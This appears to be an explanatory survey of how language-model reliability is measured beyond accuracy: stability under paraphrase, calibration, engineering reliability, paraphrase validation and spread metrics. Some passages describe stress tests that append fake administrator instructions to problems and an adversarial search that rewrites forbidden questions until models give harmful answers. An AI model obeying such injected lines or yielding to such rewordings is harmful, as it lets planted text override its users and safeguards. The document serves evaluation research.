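# Measuring the reliability of language models beyond accuracy: stability under perturbation and uncertainty

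## What an accuracy score records and what it leaves out

The reliability of a language model is how dependably it does its task over repeated use, as distinct from how well it does on average. A language model takes in text and generates text probabilistically, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Researchers usually evaluate a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report one number: aggregate accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy is the most common measure of utility, meaning any score of how well a system does its task. Other measures concern stability, the degree to which a model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question or runs the model again.

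### One cell per question

Every entry in a benchmark result depends on an item, a wording variant, a run and a scorer. An item is one question with its reference answer, such as when the Suez Canal opened, with the answer 1869. A wording variant is one way of asking that question, such as "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" or "The Suez Canal opened in which year?" The same words in a different layout also count as a variant. A run is one execution of the model on one wording. The scorer is the rule, program or judging model that labels the output, usually as correct or incorrect.

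A full record of a model's behaviour on a benchmark is a three-dimensional table of items, wordings and runs. With 1,000 items, five wordings of each and ten runs per wording, the table has 50,000 cells. An ordinary accuracy score averages 1,000 of them, one per item. That is a reasonable way to estimate average performance, but it does not show whether each chosen cell was typical of its item, because that depends on the other 49,000 cells.

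Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that accuracy is an average over test items, so a model can do badly on a minority of the population while its overall score stays high. A model may also do badly on some wordings of a single item, which the score will miss if the benchmark happens to use a wording that suits the model.

### Two models at 80 per cent

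Suppose models A and B both score 80%. Model A answers the same 80% of items correctly under every wording and always fails the other 20%. Model B answers every item correctly with probability 0.8, independently for each wording. Suppose we test both on five wordings of each item. Strict accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly under all the wordings tested, and any-correct accuracy is the share it answers correctly under at least one.

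| Measure over five wordings | Model A | Model B | Calculation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy on one wording | 80% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 32.8% | 0.8⁵ |
| Any-correct accuracy | 80% | 99.97% | 1 − 0.2⁵ |
| Correct on at least three of five | 80% | 94.2% | binomial sum |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

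B is not necessarily the worse model. A fails on the same 20% of questions each time, so a developer who identifies them can send them to a person. B can fail on any question, so sorting the questions doesn't help, but asking each one five times and taking the majority verdict raises B's accuracy to 94.2% and leaves A's unchanged. For a user who asks each question once, the two models fail equally often.

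Let pᵢ be the chance that a model answers item i correctly under a randomly chosen wording. If the outcomes on different wordings of an item are independent given pᵢ, the expected strict accuracy over k wordings is the average of pᵢᵏ across items. When pᵢ averages 0.8, expected strict accuracy is lowest if every pᵢ equals 0.8, as in model B, and highest if every pᵢ is either 0 or 1, as in model A. Real models have some items of each kind, and their strict accuracy over five wordings falls somewhere between 32.8% and 80%, but where it falls can't be determined from the accuracy score.

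Instability often does not show up as a change in accuracy when a benchmark is reworded. Suppose B answers about 80 of 100 items correctly in the original wording. On a rewording, it loses a fifth of those 80, which is 16 items, and gains four fifths of the other 20, which is also 16. The expected accuracy is still 80%, but the flip rate, here the share of items whose correctness changes, is 32%.

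In practice the gains and losses will not match exactly, so B's score will vary from wording to wording, but it will vary less on a larger benchmark. The standard deviation of B's accuracy on a single wording is 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 1.3 points with 1,000, while the expected flip rate stays at 32%. A larger benchmark gives a more precise average and, for the same reason, a score that shows less of this instability. Gains and losses also offset each other in real models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy did not change, even though for 23% of questions the label under the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority label across paraphrases.

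### Stability, correctness and calibration

Stability does not imply correctness. Model A is perfectly stable on the 20% of items that it always gets wrong, and a program that answered "1869" to every question would be perfectly stable too.

The distinction is easiest to see in tests that don't need correct answers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this kind of test from software engineering, where programmers who don't know the correct output can still check whether two outputs relate as they should. Their tool, CheckList, includes an invariance test. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the correct label, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and records a failure if the model's prediction changes. Because the test compares two predictions, it can use unlabelled text. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025),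 which applies software testing to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, also stresses that the test checks how two outputs relate, not whether either is correct.

CheckList's results show that a model's predictions can be stable and still wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. Microsoft's commercial system changed its prediction in only 2.4% of cases when they swapped one person's name for another, but it mislabelled every test sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These errors showed up only in a separate test with labelled answers.

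Stability is not always desirable either. CheckList includes directional tests, which change the input so that the output should move in a known direction, and a model fails if its output stays the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides a stronger case. Six of its seven families of perturbations, or changes to the input, leave the correct answer unchanged, but the seventh makes the question unanswerable, for example by removing a quantity that the calculation needs. The model should then refuse or flag the problem, and it fails if it still produces a number. A stability score can therefore be interpreted only alongside a statement of how the perturbation affects the correct answer. Unless stated otherwise, perturbation below means a change that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

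Calibration, a further property, is agreement between the confidence a model attaches to its answers and the rate at which those answers are correct. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a well-calibrated model that labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, each with probability 0.7, should be right about roughly 700 of them. If A and B both attach 80% confidence to every answer, both are perfectly calibrated, although A is completely stable and B is not. A could do better by attaching a confidence near 100% to the answers it always gets right and near zero to the rest. It would still be calibrated, and its confidence would be much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. B can't improve in this way because its chance of success is 0.8 on every item.

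More accurate models are not always better calibrated. Liang and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a described scene, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

### Where the variation comes from

At least three things can cause a model to give different answers to what looks like the same question, and each requires a different remedy.

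Rewording is the cause at issue in most of the discussion so far. The model's probabilities depend on the exact text it receives, and a new phrasing shifts them. Random sampling can change an answer with no rewording at all. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software commonly draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable fragment, removes the draw, and Faghih and colleagues used it so that they could attribute the differences they observed to the wording. (Even this may leave a residue: Rabanser and colleagues list rounding effects in floating-point arithmetic among the known sources of inconsistency between runs.)

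Variance and entropy both help describe such variation. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers, and it is zero when one answer is certain.

When a model's answers are sampled, its score on an item can change because the question was reworded or because the random draw differed. The two effects can be separated by dividing up the variance. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, and a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. Over both wordings the chance of success is 0.7, so the variance of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within each wording is 0.09 for the easier one and 0.25 for the harder one, which averages 0.17. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between the two success rates. Rewording therefore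 accounts for about a fifth of the total, and the random draw for the rest. The natural control is to run the same wording repeatedly, because an experimenter who runs each wording only once can estimate the total variance but cannot divide it, and may blame the wording for changes that a second run of the original question would also have produced.

The remaining cause of varying answers is ambiguity in the question. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has three correct answers, Spain, Australia and South Africa, depending on whether the asker meant women's football, men's cricket or men's rugby. A model that varies between them is responding to an underspecified question, and it would be odd to count this as the same fault as varying between 1869 and 1896 for the opening of the Suez Canal. More runs do not resolve the ambiguity, and deterministic decoding only fixes one reading, so people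 have to look at the question. Checking that two wordings mean the same thing is not enough, because both can be ambiguous in the same way.

### Reliability in the engineering sense

Software engineers had a definition of reliability long before language models. In the version of the American National Standards Institute, it is the probability that software operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt this definition in a method called HIP-LLM. They replace the period of time with a number of future tasks, n, and specify the pattern of use with an operational profile, π, a probability distribution over the tasks that users actually bring. Reliability is then

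R(n, π) = the probability that the model succeeds on all n tasks, each drawn independently from π.

If a model has a known chance θ of succeeding on one task drawn from π, its chance of completing n such tasks without failure is R(n, π) = θⁿ. A model with θ = 0.8 has an 80% chance of completing one task without failure, 33% for five tasks and 11% for ten. In practice nobody knows θ exactly, so HIP-LLM gives a range of probability distributions for it, reflecting both limited test data and vague prior knowledge.

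The profile matters because θ depends on both the model and its use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.909 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 0.552 on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from high-school examinations. At those accuracies, a user who brings nine BoolQ-like tasks for every RACE-H-like one would see a success rate of 87%, and a user with the opposite mix would see 59%. The chance of ten successes in a row is about 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with accuracies of 0.900 and 0.840, the success rate on single tasks would fall only from 89% for the first user to 85% for the second. Newer models have replaced both, but the dependence on use is general. A benchmark average implicitly weights each kind of task by its number of test items,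 even if users bring those tasks in different proportions.

Under this definition, models A and B are equally reliable if every task is a fresh draw from the benchmark's items, since both have θ = 0.8 and the same R(n, π) for every n. They can differ under other patterns of use. A user whose work falls entirely within the 80% that A handles correctly will never see A fail, whereas B will fail that user one time in five. HIP-LLM also allows one task to consist of several related prompts. If a task requires answering a question correctly in all five of the wordings that customers use, θ is still 0.8 for A but drops to 0.328 for B. Stability under rewording therefore affects engineering reliability to the extent that the task definition or the profile gives weight to rewording.

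The definition also assumes, as its proponents acknowledge, that tasks are independent, that each outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the scorer is perfect. Independence is plausible when each task begins in a fresh session, but it is false for an agent that carries memory from one task to the next.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that, besides a probability, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which may no longer apply when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. They hold that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. In contrast to the usual scoring, they count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. When a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person,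 they count that as reliable behavior. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and bounded severity of harm. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

### The utility-only baseline

That last finding suggests that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but other evidence, some of it older, suggests otherwise. In 2022, Liang and colleagues reported results from HELM, their evaluation of 30 language models on 16 core kinds of task. Alongside accuracy, it measured calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency wherever each measure applied. To measure robustness, they altered the test inputs with mild corruptions, such as misspellings and changed capitalisation, and took the model's worst score across the altered versions of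 each item. Accuracy and robustness correlated strongly.

Part of that correlation comes from how robustness is scored. A worst-case score over a set of wordings can never exceed the score on any single wording in the set, so a model with low accuracy must also have low robustness on this measure. One exception to the correlation was TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, was the third highest at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% under the corruptions. Golsefid objects that neither CheckList nor HELM shows how a reasoning model degrades as the disturbance grows, because CheckList's invariance tests are pass-or-fail and HELM was built to compare models in aggregate.

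The correlation in HELM means that a new stability measure may add little to a utility-only baseline, which is a ranking or prediction that uses only accuracy or another utility score. If a stability score ranks models in the same order as accuracy, it gives someone choosing between them no new information, yet it requires several times as many runs. The baseline fails for A and B because it predicts the same strict accuracy for both. How often real models of equal accuracy differ in this way is an empirical question, and the correlation in HELM is a reason not to assume that they often do.

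## Making perturbed inputs, grading their severity and checking that they keep the meaning

Measuring how often equally accurate models differ under rewording requires inputs that differ in form but share a correct answer. Experimenters usually choose a kind of change, generate candidates, discard those that changed too little, check that the rest keep the meaning, and then run the model. A mistake made before the model is run will look like instability in the model.

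### Kinds of change

Most perturbations belong to one of six families. A paraphrase changes the words and sentence structure. Typing noise adds misspellings and stray characters. A format change alters the layout but keeps every word. Irrelevant context adds sentences on the same topic that don't affect the answer. Added length pads the question with harmless detail to test the model on longer input. Conflicting instructions leave the question unchanged but append a misleading directive, such as a hint to multiply when the problem calls for addition.

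Each family of perturbations includes several methods. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates perturbed text, can paraphrase a question by translating it into another language and back, or by restating it with a double negative. It can also add typos using either a fixed rule or a language model that imitates human typing, because the two kinds may affect a model differently. In one of its examples, "Which describes only a physical change?" became "Whach deescribes oonly a physical change?" and a model's answer changed from right to wrong. Most people would still understand the altered question, although a person would be unlikely to type it that way.

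Conflicting instructions are the hardest perturbations to classify as preserving the answer. If the added line is presented as an administrator's instruction to ignore a discount, an experimenter who still counts the original answer as correct has decided that the line has no authority. That is sensible for text inside a maths problem, but it depends on how the experimenter defines the task rather than on what the line means.

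### A filter in three stages

Faghih and colleagues built their paraphrases in three stages. First, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question using a cue to change either its structure, such as by reordering the clauses, or its tone, such as to formal or casual. Second, they removed near-copies. They divided the number of words that the paraphrase shared with the original by the length of the shorter text, and kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8. For example, if two ten-word questions shared eight words, the score would be exactly 0.8 and the paraphrase would be removed.

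The third stage checked the meaning twice. First, GPT-4.1-mini judged, yes or no, whether the two questions had the same intent and meaning. Then a separate model tested for entailment, which means that the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another, and the pair had to score at least 0.75 in both directions. A one-way test can miss a detail that the paraphrase added or dropped. For example, "Tom bought three red apples" entails "Tom bought three apples", but not the reverse. Using a separate model also gives some protection because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a misreading that led it to write a bad one could also lead it to approve it.

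Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the filter on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Agreement was lower in mathematics, at 94.6% for the competition problems of MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Word problems contain more quantities and conditions that a paraphrase can change, which may explain the difference.

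Some experimenters use a weaker test, the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and use. The test is weaker because terms can have similar embeddings when they are related but not equivalent. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaced medical terms in exam questions with synonyms, chosen from a set of candidates by this similarity. One example replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", which keeps the meaning. Another replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

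### How faulty paraphrases add up

If a share e of paraphrases is faulty and faults occur independently, a set of k paraphrases contains at least one faulty paraphrase with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses five paraphrases per question, so a 5% fault rate would affect 22.6% of its sets. If faults are not independent, the share could range from 5%, when every paraphrase in the affected sets is faulty, to 25%, when no set has more than one faulty paraphrase.

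Faulty paraphrases affect some measures more than others. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in any wording, but 5% of the paraphrases are faulty and have a different correct answer from the original. Its average accuracy over paraphrases would be 95%. With five paraphrases per set, its strict accuracy would be only 77%, because one faulty paraphrase makes the whole set count as wrong. The majority answer would be wrong in only about 0.1% of sets, because at least three of the five paraphrases would have to be faulty. Strict accuracy and any count of sets with conflicting answers therefore need much cleaner paraphrases than an average or a majority vote does.

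Faghih and colleagues kept an average of 8.44 paraphrases per GSM8K question. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty, the complement of their human agreement, about 49% of sets would contain a fault. This estimate is probably too high, because faults are likely to cluster in questions that are hard to paraphrase. The accuracy losses on GSM8K also suggest that faults matter. All 13 models, from the weakest to the strongest, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy, and a fixed share of unanswerable or altered questions would produce about that pattern.

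To address this worry, they use a stricter filter that keeps a paraphrase only if a second judge also approves it. Human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The filter left 4.37 paraphrases per question with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge and 7.30 with GPT-5. At the lower fault rate of about 2.3%, about 10% of the GPT-5.4-mini sets and 16% of the GPT-5 sets would contain a fault. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original label differs from the majority label across paraphrases. It hardly changed for weak models. For example, Qwen-3 0.6B went from 17.7% to 18.8% under the GPT-5 check. The rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1.

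The weaker models' instability is far too large for faulty paraphrases to explain. For the strongest models, however, better checking removed a third to a half of the measured mismatch on GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because real users phrase questions in more ways than the filter allows. The filter does exclude some real phrasings, but any faulty paraphrases it lets through raise the estimate, so it may not be a lower bound.

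Other audits suggest that their filter is better than most. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of generated questions about scientific data, had people inspect 50 paraphrases from each of three models. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) audited 50 supposedly harmless paraphrases of rationales, the explanations that accompany an answer. The last column below applies the formula to five paraphrases.

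| Audit | Paraphrases found valid | Sets of five with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 98% | 10% |
| Faghih and colleagues, GSM8K | 92% | 33% |
| *InfiniteScienceGym*, GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 18% |
| *InfiniteScienceGym*, Qwen3 4B | 78% | 71% |
| *InfiniteScienceGym*, Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 91% |
| *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, lenient standard | 86% | 53% |
| *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, strict standard | 72% | 81% |

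Paraphrase quality depends heavily on the model that generates the paraphrases, and a larger model is not necessarily safer. Fluency does not help identify the bad paraphrases, because at least 94% of each model's output was rated fluent in the audit of *InfiniteScienceGym*.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so experimenters increasingly use a language model to check that perturbed inputs keep their meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) compared GPT-4o with three human raters on a five-point scale and found 94% raw agreement. But when nearly all pairs are good, even a judge that approves everything will agree with people nearly all the time. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores was only 0.447, where 1 would mean the same order, so the model was much less dependable at telling better paraphrases from worse ones. *Brittlebench* also mixed deliberately bad paraphrases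 into the human annotation, which at least tests whether raters are paying attention.

Small samples are the other difficulty. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which perturbs the requests and tool descriptions that agents receive, had a model judge 50 rewritten parameter descriptions and found none whose intent had shifted or broken. Zero failures in 50 is compatible with a true fault rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, about a quarter of five-paraphrase sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase.

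### Templates, and the history of GSM-Symbolic

Templates are one way to avoid checking each variant's meaning. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by replacing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with slots and filling each template in 50 ways. Changing the numbers changes the correct answer, so these variants are not perturbations in the sense used here, but the solution method stays the same and the new answer can be computed from the template. All 25 models tended to do worse on the variants than on the original problems. In a separate test, adding an irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

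The first of these results has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. The decline was significant in only 8, even before correcting for testing 20 models at once. They also found that the variants, though solved by the same method as the originals, contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. This changed the arithmetic, and once they controlled for the size of the numbers, the decline was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

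The other 12 models may still be unstable, because a comparison with only 100 original problems could easily miss a real drop of a few points. Eight significant results in 20 is also far more than we would expect by chance. However, the retest undermines the claim of a single cause. In phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the decline vanished when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests weak arithmetic. In gemma-2b, a small Google model, it vanished when the prompt made the model list the known quantities first.

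Writing code does not always improve robustness, though. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found it the least robust way of solving GSM-Symbolic problems for a model that already did grade-school arithmetic reliably. Such a model gains little from an interpreter, which will run the code even if it misstates the problem.

Długosz and colleagues tested no model above 30 billion parameters and did not test the irrelevant clause, so the 65% figure remains a result about models from 2024. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) starts from that result and examines which components inside a model are responsible. Newer models do lose accuracy on newly written variants of GSM8K, but the size of the loss depends on how the variants are selected. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), Grok 3 lost 1.1% on unfiltered variants, and 11 of 14 models had a significant loss.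 With the strictest filter, Grok 3 lost 14.0% and all 14 models had a significant loss.

### A ladder of severity

Golsefid perturbed the same 100 original problems using all six families above and the seventh, which makes the question unanswerable. Each family has five severity levels. A language model produced 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. The checks confirmed that the numbers were preserved, tested entailment for the families that needed it, and used a model to judge whether each change did what its family required. Golsefid assigned each test its measured level rather than the level requested from the generator.

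The entailment test checks only whether the new text entails the original. That suits added context, because the longer text can entail the shorter one but not the reverse. A paraphrase, however, could add meaning and still pass, so the judge has to catch such changes. Golsefid lists human validation as future work. The results are somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.965 on the paraphrases, which would hardly be possible if many more than 3.5% of them (weighted as described below) had acquired a different answer.

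For five of the seven families, severity depends on the share of characters that changed. If M is the number of matching characters and T the combined length of the two texts, the magnitude is

score = 1 − 2M/T.

Levels of conflicting instructions depend instead on how explicit the conflict is, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. The levels of the unanswerable family are five different reasons why a question has no answer. With simᵢ for the correctness of the answer to test i, usually 0 or 1, the two summary measures are

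Stability = Σ(simᵢ × scoreᵢ) / Σ scoreᵢ

Collapse Point = the lowest level at which accuracy is below 80% of the model's own accuracy on unperturbed problems.

Stability here is accuracy with more weight on the more heavily altered tests. It does not compare answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. The table shows Stability for each family, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one. The other models are Google's gemini-2.5-flash, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Microsoft's small phi4-mini, and all four now have successors.

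| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed accuracy | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Added length | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
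| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable question | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

Paraphrase, noise, format changes and added material barely affected the two strongest models. Only gpt-4o-mini did worse with irrelevant context, which had produced the most dramatic result in 2024, although Golsefid's distracting sentences differ from those in GSM-Symbolic. All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions. On unanswerable questions, 92–95% of responses were correct when a quantity was missing. When the premise was impossible, the three larger models succeeded on only 7–8% of questions and phi4-mini on 47%, even though the prompt included an instruction not to invent an answer in such cases.

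The breakdown by family is useful, but the weighting by magnitude is harder to defend, because the share of characters changed need not track difficulty. Appending 200 characters of harmless padding to a 200-character problem gives a magnitude of 200/600, or 0.33. Appending the instruction "Ignore the discount." gives 20/420, or about 0.05, so that test counts for a seventh as much. Yet in Golsefid's own figures, three of the four models did worse with conflicting instructions than with added length.

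Golsefid's data also allow a direct check of whether heavily altered tests are harder. If they were, weighting them more should pull Stability below plain accuracy. In the unanswerable family, Stability was higher than accuracy for at least one model, phi4-mini, which had a Stability of 0.768 while no model's accuracy exceeded 0.73. The most heavily altered tests were, on balance, easier for that model. This is weak evidence about paraphrases or noise because the unanswerable family was never meant to form a scale of surface damage, though Golsefid weights it the same way.

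No measure based only on the text can grade difficulty for every model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition mathematics, including ciphers and reversed text, which a solver has to decode before solving the problem. Although the inputs were equally distorted for all three models, the average loss in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

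The Collapse Point avoids the weighting but has other problems. Irrelevant context has 605 tests, or about 120 per level, so an accuracy near 70% at one level has a standard error of about 4 points. The error is larger if we account for the tests coming from only 100 problems. Because the measure takes the first level below the threshold, chance error at one level can determine the result even if the model recovers at the next. For unanswerable questions, a collapse at level 3 only means that the model had trouble with the third kind of question on the list, which is about values that nobody can know yet.

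### Starting from the damage

The Collapse Point measures how far up a fixed ladder a model gets before it loses a set amount of accuracy. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues posed the problem more generally in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (ICML 2024). They fixed the loss of performance and looked for the smallest change in the data that would cause it. Liu, Li and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a NeurIPS workshop paper the same year, *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*.

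Their stability score for an error rate r is the lowest cost of turning the original test set into one on which the model fails at least that often. There are two ways to change the test set. One can reword a question, or one can give it more weight, as if users asked it more often. For a question x̂ that becomes x and receives weight w, where 1 is the original weight and the average must stay at 1, the cost is

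θ₁ · w · d(x, x̂) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1).

Here d is meant to grow as the rewording departs from the original in meaning or length, and it is infinite if GPT-4 classifies the two as different questions. The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each kind of change counts. A high score means that only a large change makes the model fail.

Suppose first that rewording is forbidden and only the weights can change. For a model with error rate e below r, the cheapest shift gives extra weight to all its failures equally, and the score works out at

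θ₂ · [r log(r/e) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − e))].

This depends on the model only through its error rate. For r = 50%, models A and B from the previous section, both 80% accurate, would each score 0.22θ₂, and a model with 90% accuracy would score 0.51θ₂. So when answers are marked only right or wrong, any information the score adds beyond accuracy must come from the rewording part.

Liu and colleagues estimated this minimum with a search in which one language model repeatedly rephrased each question into harder versions, while GPT-4 checked whether the target model now failed. The true minimum is taken over all possible rewordings, and the search finds only some of them, so the score overstates stability by an unknown amount. A better search would make the same model look less stable. Because these rewordings were chosen to cause failure, unlike the ordinary paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues,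 the score is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would meet.

Another problem is that the printed formula for the distance d multiplies the ratio of the two texts' lengths by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is highest when the texts are the same. As written, the formula gives a close paraphrase a larger distance than a loose one of equal length, and it gives an unchanged question a nonzero distance. The accompanying explanation makes sense only if the formula was meant to use a measure of distance, such as one minus the similarity. If the code contains the same error, it would affect the results.

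Liu and colleagues scored eight open models of the time on 1,000 ordinary questions, and six of them on 330 forbidden ones, where failure meant giving a harmful answer. They left the two Llama 2 models out of the second test because it was extremely hard to get harmful answers from them. The ranking changed with r and with the weights given to rewording a question and to changing what users ask. Harmful rewordings succeeded slightly less often against Vicuna-13B (84.2%) than against ChatGLM2-6B (86.4%), but Vicuna-13B came out as less stable for error rates between 10% and 20%. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to look beyond success rates and consider how far a prompt had to change. It also means that anyone who ranks models this way must first decide how much weight to give a reworded question relative to a change in what users ask, because the method doesn't supply that weight.

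## Measuring how answers change when the wording changes

Running a model on several wordings of each item produces a grid of answers, and researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to summarise it. The coarsest measures compare the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark under different wordings. Finer ones compare the labels that a single item received, or the answers themselves. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The invented example below illustrates this with five arithmetic problems and four wordings, where a tick marks a correct answer.

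| Item | Correct answer | Wording 1 (original) | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 12 ✓ |
| 2 | 7 | 7 ✓ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 30 ✓ | 30 ✓ | 30 ✓ |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 ✓ | 15 ✓ | 20 | 15 ✓ |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

| Measure | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55% | 11 of 20 answers |
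| Spread | 20 points | 60% minus 40% |
| Standard deviation across wordings | 10 points | 60, 60, 40, 60 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 60% | items 1, 3 and 5 |
| Mismatch rate | 40% | items 2 and 3 |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | 33% | item 2, out of 1, 2 and 5 |
| Wrong-to-right flip rate | 50% | item 3, out of 3 and 4 |
| Items with more than one label | 60% | items 2, 3 and 5 |
| Strict accuracy | 20% | item 1 |
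| Any-correct accuracy | 80% | all but item 4 |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.30 | pairs that differ in correctness |
| Consistency rate | 50% | pairs with the same answer |

The model's answer changed on four of the five items, but comparing the score for the original wording with the score for the majority vote doesn't show this, because both are 60%.

### Spread and standard deviation

If aⱼ is the accuracy under wording j and ā is the mean over k wordings, then

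spread = highest aⱼ − lowest aⱼ

standard deviation = √[Σ(aⱼ − ā)² / (k − 1)].

Both measures need only one accuracy figure per wording, so they are easy to compute from published results. However, they do not show gains and losses that cancel out, such as those on items 2 and 3 between the first two wordings. Another weakness of spread is that it depends only on the two most extreme wordings.

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran nine open-weight models on the same questions with each of ten instructions they had written, and measured the spread in each model's accuracy. The questions came from AGIEval (2,340 questions from standardised exams), MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options each) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). One instruction lowered accuracy so sharply on AGIEval and MMLU-Pro that they left it out of their analysis. Without it, they report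 spreads of 1.5 to 10.6 points on AGIEval and 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, although their abstract gives a maximum of 10 for MMLU-Pro. On MATH the spreads were 2 to 7.9 points.

For Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, the published figures imply a spread on MMLU-Pro of 18.6 points with the excluded instruction and 9.3 without it. The instruction was to reply with only a single letter, and Nalbandyan and colleagues call its effect a curious phenomenon. It probably discouraged the model from working through the problem, whereas several of the other instructions included thinking step by step. If so, part of the spread reflects how much reasoning the instructions encouraged rather than how they were phrased.

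Nalbandyan and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options, putting every correct answer at A, then every one at B, and so on. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro moved by 4 to 13.5 points. On AGIEval, Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy ranged from 35.9% to 65.1%, which suggests a strong preference for certain positions. They point out that the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3.1 405B and 70B can be almost equal (70.5% and 69.5%) or far apart (75% and 63%). These figures are at or near the extremes of each model's range and may come from different orders, so they don't show that any one order would produce either gap.

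Sclar and colleagues, whose work Faghih and colleagues cite, found much larger spreads, with trivial format changes moving accuracy by up to 76 points. A scorer that fails to recognise an answer in an unexpected format can produce part of such a swing.

### How much spread to expect by chance

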